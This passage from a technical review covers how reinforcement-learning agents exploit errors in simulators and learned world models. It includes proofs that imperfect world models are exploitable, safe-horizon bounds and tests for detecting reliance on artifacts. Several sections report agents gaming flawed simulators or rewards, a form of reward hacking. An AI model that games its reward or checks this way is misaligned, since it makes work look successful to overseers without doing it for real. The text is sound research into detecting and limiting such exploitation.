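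The contrast is only partial. An engineer who keeps a learned model's parameters, random seed and sequence of actions can replay a faulty rollout, apart from small numerical differences between computers. It is harder to work out which other situations trigger the same fault. Bugs in a closed commercial engine can also be hard to diagnose, because users may be unable to read the code that causes them, as with the wall-climbing robots in NERO.

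Learned models are even harder to inspect when access is restricted. Si and colleagues ran their controlled test, which gives the model the true recording as history, only on the six models with public parameters. They tested Genie 3 through its web service and only on complete journeys, which makes it harder to distinguish poor memory from errors that built up earlier.

### What instability does to learning

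An unstable artifact predicts reward less well, so an agent has less reason to learn it. The two-door example shows how much less. The sign was right 90 percent of the time and the shimmer 98 percent. Suppose the shimmer now has that reliability in only a share *p* of episodes and appears at a random door in the rest. Its overall reliability is

$$0.98p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.48p$$

The shimmer's overall accuracy exceeds 90 percent only if *p*, the share of episodes in which it works, is above five-sixths. If it works in half the episodes, it is right 74 percent of the time, and an ideal learner follows the sign instead. Yang and colleagues' language model likewise ignored a formatting cue that was not reliable enough.

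The calculation assumes that the agent can't tell the two kinds of episode apart. If it can, perhaps because the shimmer is reliable only when the agent approaches from the left, the best policy is to follow the shimmer in those episodes and the sign in the others. With half the episodes of each kind, that policy scores 94 percent, compared with 90 percent for always following the sign. Its reliance on the shimmer is also harder to detect, because a tester who removes the shimmer only when the agent approaches from the right will see no change and may conclude that the agent ignores the shimmer.

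The agent may also be able to choose which side it approaches from. It can then make an unstable artifact reliable by always creating the conditions in which it works, just as Suau and colleagues' agents made location a reliable clue by keeping to one route. Instability therefore protects best against artifacts that vary for reasons the policy can neither observe nor influence, such as the random seed, and much less against those that depend on the camera's path or on earlier actions. When an agent learns one of the latter, an engineer has to recreate the history that triggers it to find it, and cannot fix it by simply deleting a line of code.

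### Generated scenes in an ordinary engine

Some systems, like *SceneSmith* and *EmbodiedGen V2*, generate a world and run it in an ordinary physics engine. *EmbodiedGen V2* starts from a written task, such as putting fruit on a plate. A language model lists the objects the scene needs, other networks generate their shapes, and a vision-language model estimates their size, mass and friction. The system then places the objects and lets gravity settle them. Wang and colleagues inspected 150 of these worlds and could use 83.3 percent without changes. Faults in the rest included objects that were the wrong size or stood unstably.

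A wrong mass in such a world is stored as a number in a file, so an engineer can read and correct it. It also stays the same every time the scene loads. Faults may differ between scenes, but a systematic error in the vision-language model's mass estimates would affect every scene.

In *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a language model writes code that builds scenes in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine, and revises the scenes after automatic checks for collisions, unsupported objects and a poor match with the request. The rate of faults depends heavily on the model. For scenes built from text alone, the score for avoiding collisions was 0.99 out of 1 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.37 with the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The system also saves useful procedures for later scenes, so a mistake in a saved procedure could become a stable artifact of many worlds.

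Agents trained in these worlds improved on navigation benchmarks they had not seen. Success was 18 percentage points higher when the system adjusted new worlds to the agent's current ability than when it used a fixed set. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Failures to Learnable Worlds*, similarly generated homes that targeted each agent's weaknesses. They kept only tasks the agent completed in two or three of five attempts. For two of their three agents, the gains extended to scans of real buildings. Selecting worlds this way could favour those where an artifact occasionally helps the agent, but the gains in scanned buildings suggest this was not the main effect.

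### Where the EmbodiedGen V2 results come from

*EmbodiedGen V2* reports that training in its worlds raised a robot policy's success rate from 9.7 to 79.8 percent in simulation and from 21.7 to 75.0 percent on a real robot. The figures come from an earlier paper with some of the same authors, *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Choi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve a policy that imitated recorded demonstrations, on tasks of placing one object on another. They trained it in 100 generated scenes in ManiSkill 3, an ordinary robot simulator, and varied the lighting, the camera and the positions of objects. The simulator computed the physics, and the reward came from its record of the objects' positions, so no network predicted either.

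The simulated figure describes one trained policy on the same 100 scenes it trained in. Other policies, trained on 50 scenes, succeeded in 80.5 percent of attempts in those scenes and 77.9 percent in the other 50. With a single training scene, the corresponding figures were 94.3 and 53.2 percent, so training on more scenes made the policies depend much less on particular ones. But all these scenes came from one generator, EmbodiedGen. In 25 scenes with objects from a different generator, the policies trained on 50 scenes succeeded 63.3 percent of the time. The two generators' scenes were about equally hard for the original imitation policy, which had success rates near 10 percent in both. Some of what the trained policies learned may therefore have been specific to EmbodiedGen's objects, although ordinary differences in shape could also explain the drop.

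The real-robot test covered 12 scenes, with ten attempts per scene for each policy. Successes rose from 26 to 90 out of 120, and the share of attempts with execution errors, such as dropped objects, fell from 66.7 to 18.3 percent. This is good evidence that generated scenes can help a real robot, but it does not show that learned physics can, because the physics was hand-written. Any artifacts in the scenes did too little harm to cancel the benefit.

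Choi and colleagues also come closest to comparing the two kinds of simulator. They trained another policy in three hand-designed scenes. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of attempts in those scenes and 36.0 percent in the generated scenes, while policies trained in three generated scenes averaged 60.0 percent in the full generated set. Policies trained on the same generator's scenes had an advantage in that test. A fairer test used scans of real objects that neither kind of policy had trained on. The policy trained in hand-designed scenes succeeded 35.2 percent of the time, and policies trained in just one generated scene averaged 42.3 percent. However, Choi and colleagues did not try the policy trained in hand-designed scenes on the robot or look for artifacts, and all the policies trained with hand-written physics.

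For a direct comparison, researchers would have to train the same agent on the same task in a hand-built simulator and in a learned world model. They would then identify the artifacts that raised the agent's return in each, and check which ones persisted with a new seed, a longer rollout and a retrained model.

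## Can an imperfect simulator be safe to train in?

An imperfect simulator can be safe enough to train in, but almost none ranks every pair of policies correctly, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves under fairly general conditions. The paper also derives how long the planning horizon can be, for a simulator of a given accuracy, before the ranking mistakes become large. Neither result shows how often training ends in a bad policy.

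### When a simulator counts as exploitable

Let *J*(π) be the return of a policy π in the true environment and *Ĵ*(π) its return in the simulator. Both use the same reward function and differ only in what follows each action. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

Suppose a robot meets a red valve or a blue valve equally often and earns one point for turning it. Its policy consists of two numbers, the probability *p* that it tries a red valve and the probability *q* that it tries a blue one. Real red valves turn in 80 percent of attempts and real blue ones in 40 percent, but the simulator has these figures swapped. The returns are

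$$J = 0.4p + 0.2q, \qquad \hat J = 0.2p + 0.4q$$

A policy that tries 60 percent of red valves and 40 percent of blue ones earns 0.32 in reality and 0.28 in the simulator. Reversing the two probabilities lowers the real reward to 0.28 and raises the simulated reward to 0.32, so the simulator is exploitable. But trying every valve is the best policy in both worlds, so an agent that trained to the optimum in this simulator would learn the best real policy.

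The definition covers every policy the agent could have, including those that training would never produce, so it applies to much more than the Doom agent making fireballs vanish.

### Why misranked pairs are almost unavoidable

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable, and a policy that observes the full state. It excludes trivial models, in which every policy earns the same return, and simulators equivalent to the true environment, which rank all policies in the same order as the true environment does, even if their predictions are wrong.

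The last condition is that the set of available policies contains an open subset, meaning that it includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. Under these conditions, every simulator is exploitable.

The proof compares the gradients of the two returns. At any policy, the gradient of *J* is the direction of change that raises the real return fastest, and the gradient of *Ĵ* is the direction that raises the simulated return fastest. If the two directions differ, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. In the valve example, the gradients are (0.4, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4), so raising *p* and lowering *q* by the same small amount raises the real return and lowers the simulated one. The opposite change does the reverse, so the simulator misranks the two resulting policies.

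The simulator can be safe only if the gradients of the real and simulated returns point in the same direction throughout the open subset. The harder half of the proof shows that the simulator is then equivalent to the true environment, a case the theorem excludes. A policy's return is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement on a small region extends to all policies. Policies with equal real returns also form a connected set, and moving through that set leaves the simulated return unchanged. The simulated return therefore depends only on the real return and rises with it, so both returns rank policies in the same order.

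Keeping only good policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best return, and the set of all nearly deterministic policies. But misranking good policies may lower the real return only slightly. For example, a robot that tries every red valve and 99 percent of blue ones earns 0.598 in reality, while one that tries every blue valve and 99 percent of red ones earns 0.596.

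A neural network with far fewer parameters than the environment has states can't produce every small variation of a policy, so the set of policies it can represent doesn't contain the open subset that the theorem requires. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to such a network, although nothing suggests that small networks generally avoid misranked pairs.

### Wrong rewards and wrong physics

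The definition adapts an earlier one for flawed rewards from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), which calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment. The paper also proves the corresponding theorem, that on any policy set with an open subset, a proxy reward is hackable unless it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

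Their theorem for finite sets of policies is more encouraging. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and bedroom, this proxy reward never reverses the true order of any two sets of rooms. If the owner rewards it only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

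The first proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or does not. If it could also choose at random, always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time would earn 1.5 true points and 0.5 proxy points. Cleaning only the attic would earn 1 of each, so the proxy would rank this second policy higher even though its true reward is lower.

Skalse and colleagues prove that a finite set of policies always has some safe proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. They start with the true reward and change it gradually until it reverses the order of at least one pair of policies. A pair must tie before its order reverses. At the first tie, the changed reward ranks two policies equally that the true reward ranks differently, but it has not reversed any pair, so it is a safe proxy. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from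 the original statement. The policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. Otherwise every pair ties at once and the proxy is trivial.

This argument does not carry over to simulators. A reward can be any number, and the return is a weighted sum of rewards. Transition probabilities, however, must be between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and they affect the return in a more complicated way because each step affects all later ones. There may therefore be no path from the true transitions to a model that reverses a pair.

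A two-state example shows that a simulator cannot always be both safe and different from the real world in how it ranks policies. In each state, one action earns a point and the other earns nothing. The three available policies are one that always picks the rewarded action, one that never does, and one that picks it in only one of the states. The first earns the most and the second the least, however the world moves between the states. Every simulator therefore ranks the three correctly.

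With a finite set of policies, an interesting safe simulator is not guaranteed to exist, but a given simulator can still be safe. For example, if the real returns of a shortlist of policies all differ by at least *g*, a simulator that misjudges each return by less than *g*/2 will rank the whole list correctly. It is an open question whether some general condition guarantees a safe but non-equivalent simulator for a finite set.

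If a simulator misranks two policies, some flawed reward in the true environment would misrank them too. The reverse is not true, because when reward depends only on the action and the policies ignore the state, two rewards can rank the policies differently even though changing the simulator never changes the ranking. This partly supports Krakovna and colleagues' decision to group simulator bugs with flawed rewards, at least for ranking.

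### From model error to a safe horizon

Misranked pairs are nearly unavoidable, so it is more useful to ask how large the mistakes can be. The simulation lemma, a standard result, helps answer this by limiting how far a policy's simulated return can be from its real one.

Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1. With discount factor γ, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to *h* = 1/(1 − γ), called the effective horizon. It is 10 steps when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator puts on the wrong next state, over all states and actions, and let $\epsilon_R$ be its largest error in predicting reward. The original lemma states that

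$$|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)| \le \epsilon_R\,h + \delta\,h(h-1)$$

Reward errors add up in proportion to the horizon, while transition errors grow roughly with its square, because a wrong state also affects every later step.

Lobel and Parr (2024) point out in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* that this bound can exceed the largest possible return. With a horizon of 100 and δ of 0.02, no return can exceed 100, but the bound allows an error of 198. This happens because the usual proof counts newly misplaced probability at every step, even after the simulator has misplaced all of it.

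Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and simulated distributions over states still overlap. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − δ of the overlap, so at least (1 − δ)<sup>*t*</sup> remains after *t* steps. If the reward function is correct, only the rest can cause an error:

$$B=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[1-(1-\delta)^t\big] = h-\frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}$$

In the same example, the limit falls to about 66. No general bound can be lower, because the error is exactly *B* when the real agent stays forever in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step and the simulated agent moves to a state with zero value with probability δ at each step.

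To get from return errors to rankings, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* introduces a tolerance ε. A simulator is ε-exploitable if for some pair of policies the real return favours one by more than ε and the simulated return favours the other by more than ε. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$\big[J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi')-J(\pi')\big] > 2\varepsilon$$

Neither bracket can exceed *B*, so such a pair can exist only if *B* is greater than ε. Setting *B* equal to ε and solving for *h* gives the longest horizon that rules such pairs out, which the paper calls the safe horizon. With *m* = (1 + ε)/2, it is

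$$H = m+\sqrt{m^2+\varepsilon\,\frac{1-\delta}{\delta}}$$

The simulator is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies at any effective horizon up to *H*. For a tolerance of 1, *H* is 1 + 1/√δ, where δ is the model error. An error of 0.01 gives a safe horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.0001 gives 101, so making the simulator a hundred times more accurate lengthens the safe horizon only about ninefold.

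That comparison holds the tolerance at one point, which is a much stricter demand over 101 steps than over 11. If the tolerance is instead a fixed fraction *c* of the largest possible return, the condition *B* ≤ *ch* becomes

$$h \le 1+\frac{c}{(1-c)\,\delta}$$

and the horizon grows almost in proportion to accuracy:

| Model error δ | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1 point | Safe horizon, tolerance of 1/11 of the maximum return |
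|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 steps | 1.1 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 11 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 1,001 steps |

An engineer who cares about relative performance therefore gets much more from a better simulator than the square-root rule suggests.

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) discusses a 2015 bound by Jiang and colleagues which implies that an agent should plan less far ahead when its model is based on less data. Keeping imagined rollouts short puts the same advice into practice.

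### Why the bound is hard to use

The model error δ is the largest error in any state, even one the agent rarely visits. If a world model predicts with certainty that a box will jump into an open hand, but it never does in reality, δ is 1. The safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 is then two steps, even if every other prediction is perfect. This caution is justified because a policy could seek out that one situation. But the formula gives almost no guarantee for the simulators described so far, many of which have at least one such fault. Engineers also can't measure δ without checking every state and action.

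The measure also counts harmless errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe an environment with a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the scene badly but gets every policy's return exactly right. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove that some models with the largest possible transition error still give every policy its exact value, and that an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal actions.

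Even when δ is known, real mistakes can be much smaller than the bound. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives an example with a three-state environment, a maximum return of 10 and a simple family of policies. Two inaccurate simulators, with errors of 0.81 and 0.64, were exploitable up to tolerances of 0.66 and 4.35, while the bound allowed 8.79 and 8.52. A third simulator, with an error of 0.14, ranked the whole family correctly, although the bound allowed mistakes of up to 5.58.

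Zhu and colleagues compare a proposed policy with one the agent already has, instead of judging the whole simulator. They accept the new policy only if its predicted advantage exceeds a bound on the model's error for that comparison. A rejected policy may still be better, since the evidence may be too weak to show it.

### Does training find the misranked pairs?

Skalse and colleagues note that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking, and the same is true of exploitable simulators. Some misranked pairs of policies are harmless because training would never reach either policy.

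Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, tested this on two simulated tasks, a running cheetah and a walking figure. For each task, they trained 45 policies in the original simulator and fitted a model to 500,000 recorded steps. They then ranked the policies by return in each and compared the rankings. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.962 for running and 0.800 for walking. This means that about 98 and 90 percent of policy pairs were in the same order in the simulator and the model.

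The model could rank well despite wrong predictions because shared errors cancel. If *e*(π) is the real return minus the predicted return, then for two policies π and μ

$$\big[J(\pi)-J(\mu)\big]-\big[\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\mu)\big]=e(\pi)-e(\mu)$$

A simulator that underestimates two policies by 30 points each still ranks them correctly. An exploit is dangerous because the error favors the policy that uses it, which can change the ranking. For example, MuJoCo doesn't model the wake, which probably inflates the score of a fluttering fish much more than that of a fish with a slow stroke.

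None of the 45 policies had trained in the learned model, so none could have learned to exploit it. Ariq and Ahmad therefore trained ten policies per task for another 500 updates inside the frozen model. Average real return fell by 22.4 points on the running task and 28.5 on the walking task. The model ranked the old and new versions of a policy in the wrong order in 30 percent of cases for running and 20 percent for walking. Predicted return also fell on average, by 4.6 points for running and 17.5 for walking, so the policies were not generally gaining predicted reward at the expense of real reward. Most of the drop in real return seems to have come from poor updates whose effects the model underestimated. The test was short, and longer training might have led to more exploitation, as it did in Yin and colleagues' video models.

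One policy from the running task shows a weakness in the relaxed definition. Between two versions of the policy, the real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while the predicted return rose from 371.6 to 372.9. The simulator ranked the second version higher although its real return was 178.8 points lower. At a tolerance of 2, the pair would still not count as exploitable, because the predicted returns differed by only 1.3. An engineer who wants to limit real losses should use *B* directly. Lobel and Parr show that the best policy in the simulator loses at most 2*B* compared with the best real policy. Within the safe horizon, this bound is at most twice the tolerance, but outside that horizon a simulator can pass the relaxed test and still allow a large loss.

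Another possible definition compares the trained policy with a starting point, called the reference policy. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs only when optimizing a proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the reference policy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops this framework further. Applied to simulators, the definition would exclude the valve robot's harmless misranking but include the running policy's collapse.

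*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys recent work on world models and finds that papers seldom report how far policies exploit a model's errors. Dann and colleagues propose building this measure into training. Their simulator learns to minimize the largest gap between real and simulated returns over all policies, while an adversary searches for policies that widen it. Reducing that gap also reduces the largest possible mistake in ranking policies, by the same argument that gives the safe horizon.

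*RENEW* (2026), a follow-up to the inevitability theorem, argues that in practice agents exploit a model mostly where it is uncertain. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy corrected models of small mazes using judgments of which of two imagined rollouts was more realistic. With 1,600 judgments focused on uncertain areas, the share of correct predictions in ten-by-ten mazes rose from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. This makes exploitation less likely, but they measured the model's accuracy and did not test whether agents exploited it less.

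### Cues that the theorem does not cover

The theorem and the safe horizon concern the simulator's errors about what happens after an action. They assume that the simulator and the true environment have the same states, starting conditions and reward, and that the policy sees the full state. A robot with a camera sees only part of the state. Researchers can treat such a robot as acting on its beliefs about the hidden state, but the set of possible beliefs is infinite, so the theorem's proof does not apply.

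The formula does not account for the failure in CoinRun, where agents ran past the coin when only its position changed between training and test. Someone who compared the physics would find a model error of zero and, from the formula, an unlimited safe horizon.

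## How can reliance on an artifact be detected?

The researchers could easily detect the CoinRun agents' reliance on the coin's position by moving the coin, because they already suspected that its position mattered. When engineers don't suspect a particular artifact, they need a second simulator, access to the target setting, or a method that searches for problems nobody has thought of.

### Removing or reversing a suspect

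The simplest test is to remove the suspected artifact, change nothing else, and measure the change in return. Reversing the artifact is often more informative. Suppose the agent at the two doors follows the shimmer whenever it appears and otherwise follows the sign. Removing the shimmer understates this reliance, because the agent then uses the sign and its score falls only from 98 to 90 percent. Moving the shimmer to the opposite door in every episode lowers the score to 2 percent, because the agent still follows it.

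In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) ran such a test on an agent that played Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. They used a version of the game whose internal state they could edit, and changed only the score on the screen. They reset it to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, held it constant, or made it count down from 3,000. The displayed score has no effect on the game, but the agent's reward changed in every case, typically because the agent died early. The agent was evidently using the score to choose its actions, perhaps as a clock.

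A common flaw in removal tests is that the edit itself can disrupt the agent. A black rectangle over the score, for example, might lower the return simply because the network has never seen a black rectangle. Editing the game's state avoids this problem, and covering an equally large but irrelevant patch helps control for it. A video world model has no stored score to edit. An engineer can paint over a frame, but the model may then change other things too, much as painting a tree onto a field altered CycleGAN's map far beyond the tree.

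Removing an exploit can also make the task harder, so the drop in return may overstate the agent's reliance. Hüyük, Koblitz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the drop from the generalization regret, which uses a second policy trained in the test environment:

$$\text{drop} = J_{\text{train}}(\pi_{\text{train}}) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi_{\text{train}}), \qquad \text{regret} = J_{\text{test}}(\pi_{\text{test}}) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi_{\text{train}})$$

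The regret for DEBiT, the image-navigation agent, is the 22 points that came from training with wall sliding. The regret for the small network in the same study is −23 points, so regret is only useful if training in the test environment works well.

### The hint-pixel experiment

Attribution maps, such as the saliency maps that highlighted the timer in *Sonic*, can suggest which artifact an agent relies on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues tested whether such maps can expose an agent that plays well for the wrong reason.

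Researchers added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. The brightness of these pixels showed which action a strong expert agent was most likely to choose. The researchers then trained one set of agents to predict the expert's choices, which these agents could do from the hint pixels alone. Control agents were trained the same way but with random hint pixels, so they had to use the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two sets apart by watching them play.

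To make a map, they blurred a small region around each point (*i*, *j*) of the frame *I* and measured how much the agent's raw action scores *u* changed:

$$S(i,j)=\tfrac12\,\lVert u(I)-u(I'_{ij})\rVert^2$$

Here *I′* is the frame with that region blurred. In all three games, the maps clearly separated the agents that read the hints from the control agents.

The researchers also showed videos of two Breakout agents to 31 students, first without the maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

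| Answer | Video only | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that read the hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, 67.7 percent correctly said that the first agent mainly used the hint pixels. Some still chose the ball because the agent attended to both in some frames.

This is good evidence that a map can reveal a strong, localized cue. But the agents learned by imitation, not from reward, and the researchers had planted the cue. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) note in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that this was the only case in which those researchers checked their maps against a known answer.

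### When attribution maps mislead

In Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player's character. This led Atrey and colleagues to discover that the agent did depend on the score, but the maps did not show how the agent used it. When they altered the score, the reward changed by different amounts while the maps stayed nearly the same.

An attribution map can also suggest a strategy that the agent doesn't have. In Breakout, a bright patch over a gap in the bricks seems to show that the agent aims at gaps. When Atrey and colleagues moved the gap to the other side of the screen, the highlighting did not follow it consistently. They also examined 46 claims that other papers had based on such maps and found further evidence for only three.

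Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case where the user does not know which artifact to suspect. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Attribution maps could confirm reliance on the tag or stripes if the user suspected them and examined images that contained them. The maps were less effective for the blur, and they sometimes highlighted an artifact that the classifier did not use.

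In a study with 200 people, none of the explanation methods helped participants detect the problem unless the researchers had told them what to look for. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some methods may still reveal unknown cues. Even so, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) cites evidence that some maps barely respond to changes in the network's parameters and that imperceptible changes to an image can alter a map.

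Most accidental artifacts in generated worlds are probably more like the blur than the hint pixels. A computer can produce maps for millions of frames, but someone still has to recognize that a highlighted patch is an artifact. Maps are also little help with an exploit like wall sliding, where the fault is in what the agent's action does. They are best used to choose candidates for a removal test.

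### Running the policy in a second simulator

An engineer who doesn't suspect a particular artifact can run the trained policy in another simulator of the same task. A policy that depends on how PhysX separates overlapping objects should do worse in MuJoCo, which separates them gradually. But it might also do worse because of an ordinary difference in friction. It is a stronger sign of reliance on an artifact if one policy's score drops much more than the scores of other policies that had done equally well in the original simulator.

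The test can only reveal errors that differ between the simulators. If *c*(π) is the error in a policy's return that both share, and *a*(π) and *b*(π) are the errors specific to each, then

$$\hat J_A(\pi)-\hat J_B(\pi)=\big[J(\pi)+c(\pi)+a(\pi)\big]-\big[J(\pi)+c(\pi)+b(\pi)\big]=a(\pi)-b(\pi)$$

The shared error cancels out. Two engines may, for instance, load the same robot file with the same wrong mass.

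Separately written programs can share a fault if they have a common origin. Maier and colleagues built two versions of an Atari emulator in different programming languages. They compared each with an existing emulator, and then with each other to catch bugs that one version shared with the original. Both versions reproduce the original exactly on all 64 games tested, as intended, but a fault that both copied from the original would pass every comparison.

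Many methods treat disagreement between predictions as a warning that a learned world model may be wrong. One described in *No Free Checker* (2026) samples five imagined futures and stops predicting further ahead when they differ too much. Disagreement can miss errors that models share through their training data. If no recording shows a robot missing its grasp, several separately trained networks may all predict that the object rises even when the robot misses.

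In *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to judge whether imagined attempts succeed. When it rates an attempt successful, they replay the same actions in the same world model with fresh random noise, and discard the attempt if it rates the replay a failure. They trained policies with and without this check and tested them in LIBERO, an ordinary robot simulator. The check raised the average success rate from 49.4 to 52.3 percent with one world model and from 54.5 to 57.1 percent with another. The largest gains were on long tasks, where prediction errors have more time to build up.

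A replay check removes more of the false successes caused by unstable artifacts than by stable ones. If a false success appears in 30 percent of replays, the check discards 70 percent of the attempts that first produced it. If it appears in 95 percent, the check discards only 5 percent. Yet stable artifacts are the easiest for an agent to learn to use. The check also misses any mistake that the judge makes every time.

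For generated worlds, a generator with a different design and different training data makes a better second simulator. Choi and colleagues came close to this when they tested with objects from another generator, but both sets of scenes ran on the same physics engine.

### Comparing predicted and achieved return

An engineer with access to the target setting can compare the return the simulator predicts with the return the policy achieves there. With several policies, the engineer can also use the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient to check whether the simulator ranks them correctly. When policies exploited the humanoid's world model, the developers ran those policies on the real robot, which helped them find where the model was wrong.

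This test can be run without suspecting a particular artifact beforehand, and it can reveal errors that every available simulator shares. But a low return could be due to an exploit or just a weak motor, and the test doesn't distinguish between them. It can also miss a cue that still leads to reward in the test environment. For example, an agent that runs right in every level would pass if the coin were still at the right-hand end.

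Real trials are also few. With 20 trials and a true success rate of 80 percent, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a gap of 10 points could easily be due to chance. Many generated worlds, such as a generated candy store, also have no real counterpart in which to repeat an attempt, so real trials can test the policy but not each world it trained in.

### Learning a simulator's blind spots

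*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses feedback from a person watching the agent in the target setting to predict where a policy trained in simulation will make costly mistakes. In its example, a self-driving car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles would confidently drive on when it should pull over for an ambulance.

In their definition, a state in the simulator is a blind spot if at least one real situation looks the same to the agent but makes its learned action unacceptable. Because one bad outcome is enough to establish a blind spot, many good outcomes do not rule it out. An expert either performs the task or watches the agent and corrects it. The system combines the resulting labels, which often conflict, and trains a classifier to predict blind spots in states the expert never saw. The agent then asks for help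 in the predicted blind spots.

The researchers tested this in two simple games. In their version of FlappyBird, a bird flies between pipes, and flying high near copper pipes costs 100 points. The agent cannot tell what a pipe is made of, and its training rewarded flying high. These are the results when the expert objects only to more serious mistakes:

| How the agent decides when to ask | Average reward | Decisions on which it asks |
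|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.7 | 100% |
| Learns from corrections | −125.4 | 14% |
| Learns from demonstrations, counting every difference from the expert as a mistake | −186.5 | 23% |
| Never asks | −316.2 | 0% |
| Learns from demonstrations, after the expert reviews each difference | −373.5 | 5% |

Surprisingly, the reviewed demonstrations did worse than never asking. The expert flies low near copper pipes, and from there the agent's different choice is still acceptable. The classifier therefore marks those states as safe and learns nothing about the dangerous ones, which the expert never enters. Corrections work better because they cover the states where the agent gets into trouble.

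Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied features missing from a simulator, but their definition of a blind spot also fits some exploits. For example, driving along a wall works in Habitat but not in a real room, even though the wall looks the same in both. Their expert was a program, and a person would be slower and less consistent. The method can cover worlds that nobody has inspected only if the blind spots there resemble ones the expert has already encountered.

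### Did the agent fail to see or fail to decide?

Once a policy has failed in a test environment, Hüyük and colleagues can narrow down the fault. They split the policy into a recognition part ρ, which turns an image into features, and a decision part *d*, which turns features into actions. They freeze ρ and retrain *d* in the test environment. The generalization regret then splits into

$$R_{\text{rec}}=J_{\text{test}}(\pi_{\text{test}})-J_{\text{test}}(\rho_{\text{train}},d_{\text{test}})$$
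$$R_{\text{dec}}=J_{\text{test}}(\rho_{\text{train}},d_{\text{test}})-J_{\text{test}}(\rho_{\text{train}},d_{\text{train}})$$

Decision regret is the loss that retraining the decision part removes. Recognition regret is the loss that remains because the features lack something the task requires.

In one experiment, an agent picks up a key and opens a door in a small maze. The door's colour always matched its location during training, but every door was grey in the test. On a scale where the largest possible loss is 1, an agent that could see everything had a decision regret of 0.65 and a recognition regret of 0.26. An agent whose view included false doors, so that only colour identified the right one, had a decision regret of 0.23 and a recognition regret of 0.61.

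Hüyük and colleagues also added a frame counter to a deterministic version of Pong, then changed the starting position without changing the counter. An agent that saw the whole screen lost 0.655, nearly all of it decision regret. Its features still contained the information it needed to play, although this wasn't visible in its behaviour.

An engineer can use the split to identify which part of the network to repair, but not which artifact caused the problem. The method also requires retraining in the test environment, which engineers often hope to avoid. For generated worlds, a trusted simulator could serve as the test environment, but the test would miss any artifact that the simulator and generator share.

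### Agents that hunt for bugs

Testers can find artifacts by letting an agent exploit them. For example, game testers can reward an agent for reaching new places, and it may find a way through a wall that should be solid. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing learned world models in a similar way, by checking whether a policy can exploit false contacts, visual artifacts or loopholes in the reward. According to the paper, a model that fails this test may still be useful for ranking policies over short periods, but is unsafe for unsupervised training.

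An agent trained to find bugs should not receive the usual penalty for unfamiliar behaviour, because the engineer wants it to reach the places where the model is wrong. This method suits worlds that no one has inspected, because it can run in thousands of them and does not require engineers to suspect a particular bug first. But the policy that engineers plan to deploy may not rely on a bug that the agent finds, and a different agent may find bugs that this one missed. A person or an automated check also has to recognize the bug in the rollout.

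### Spotting impossible events automatically

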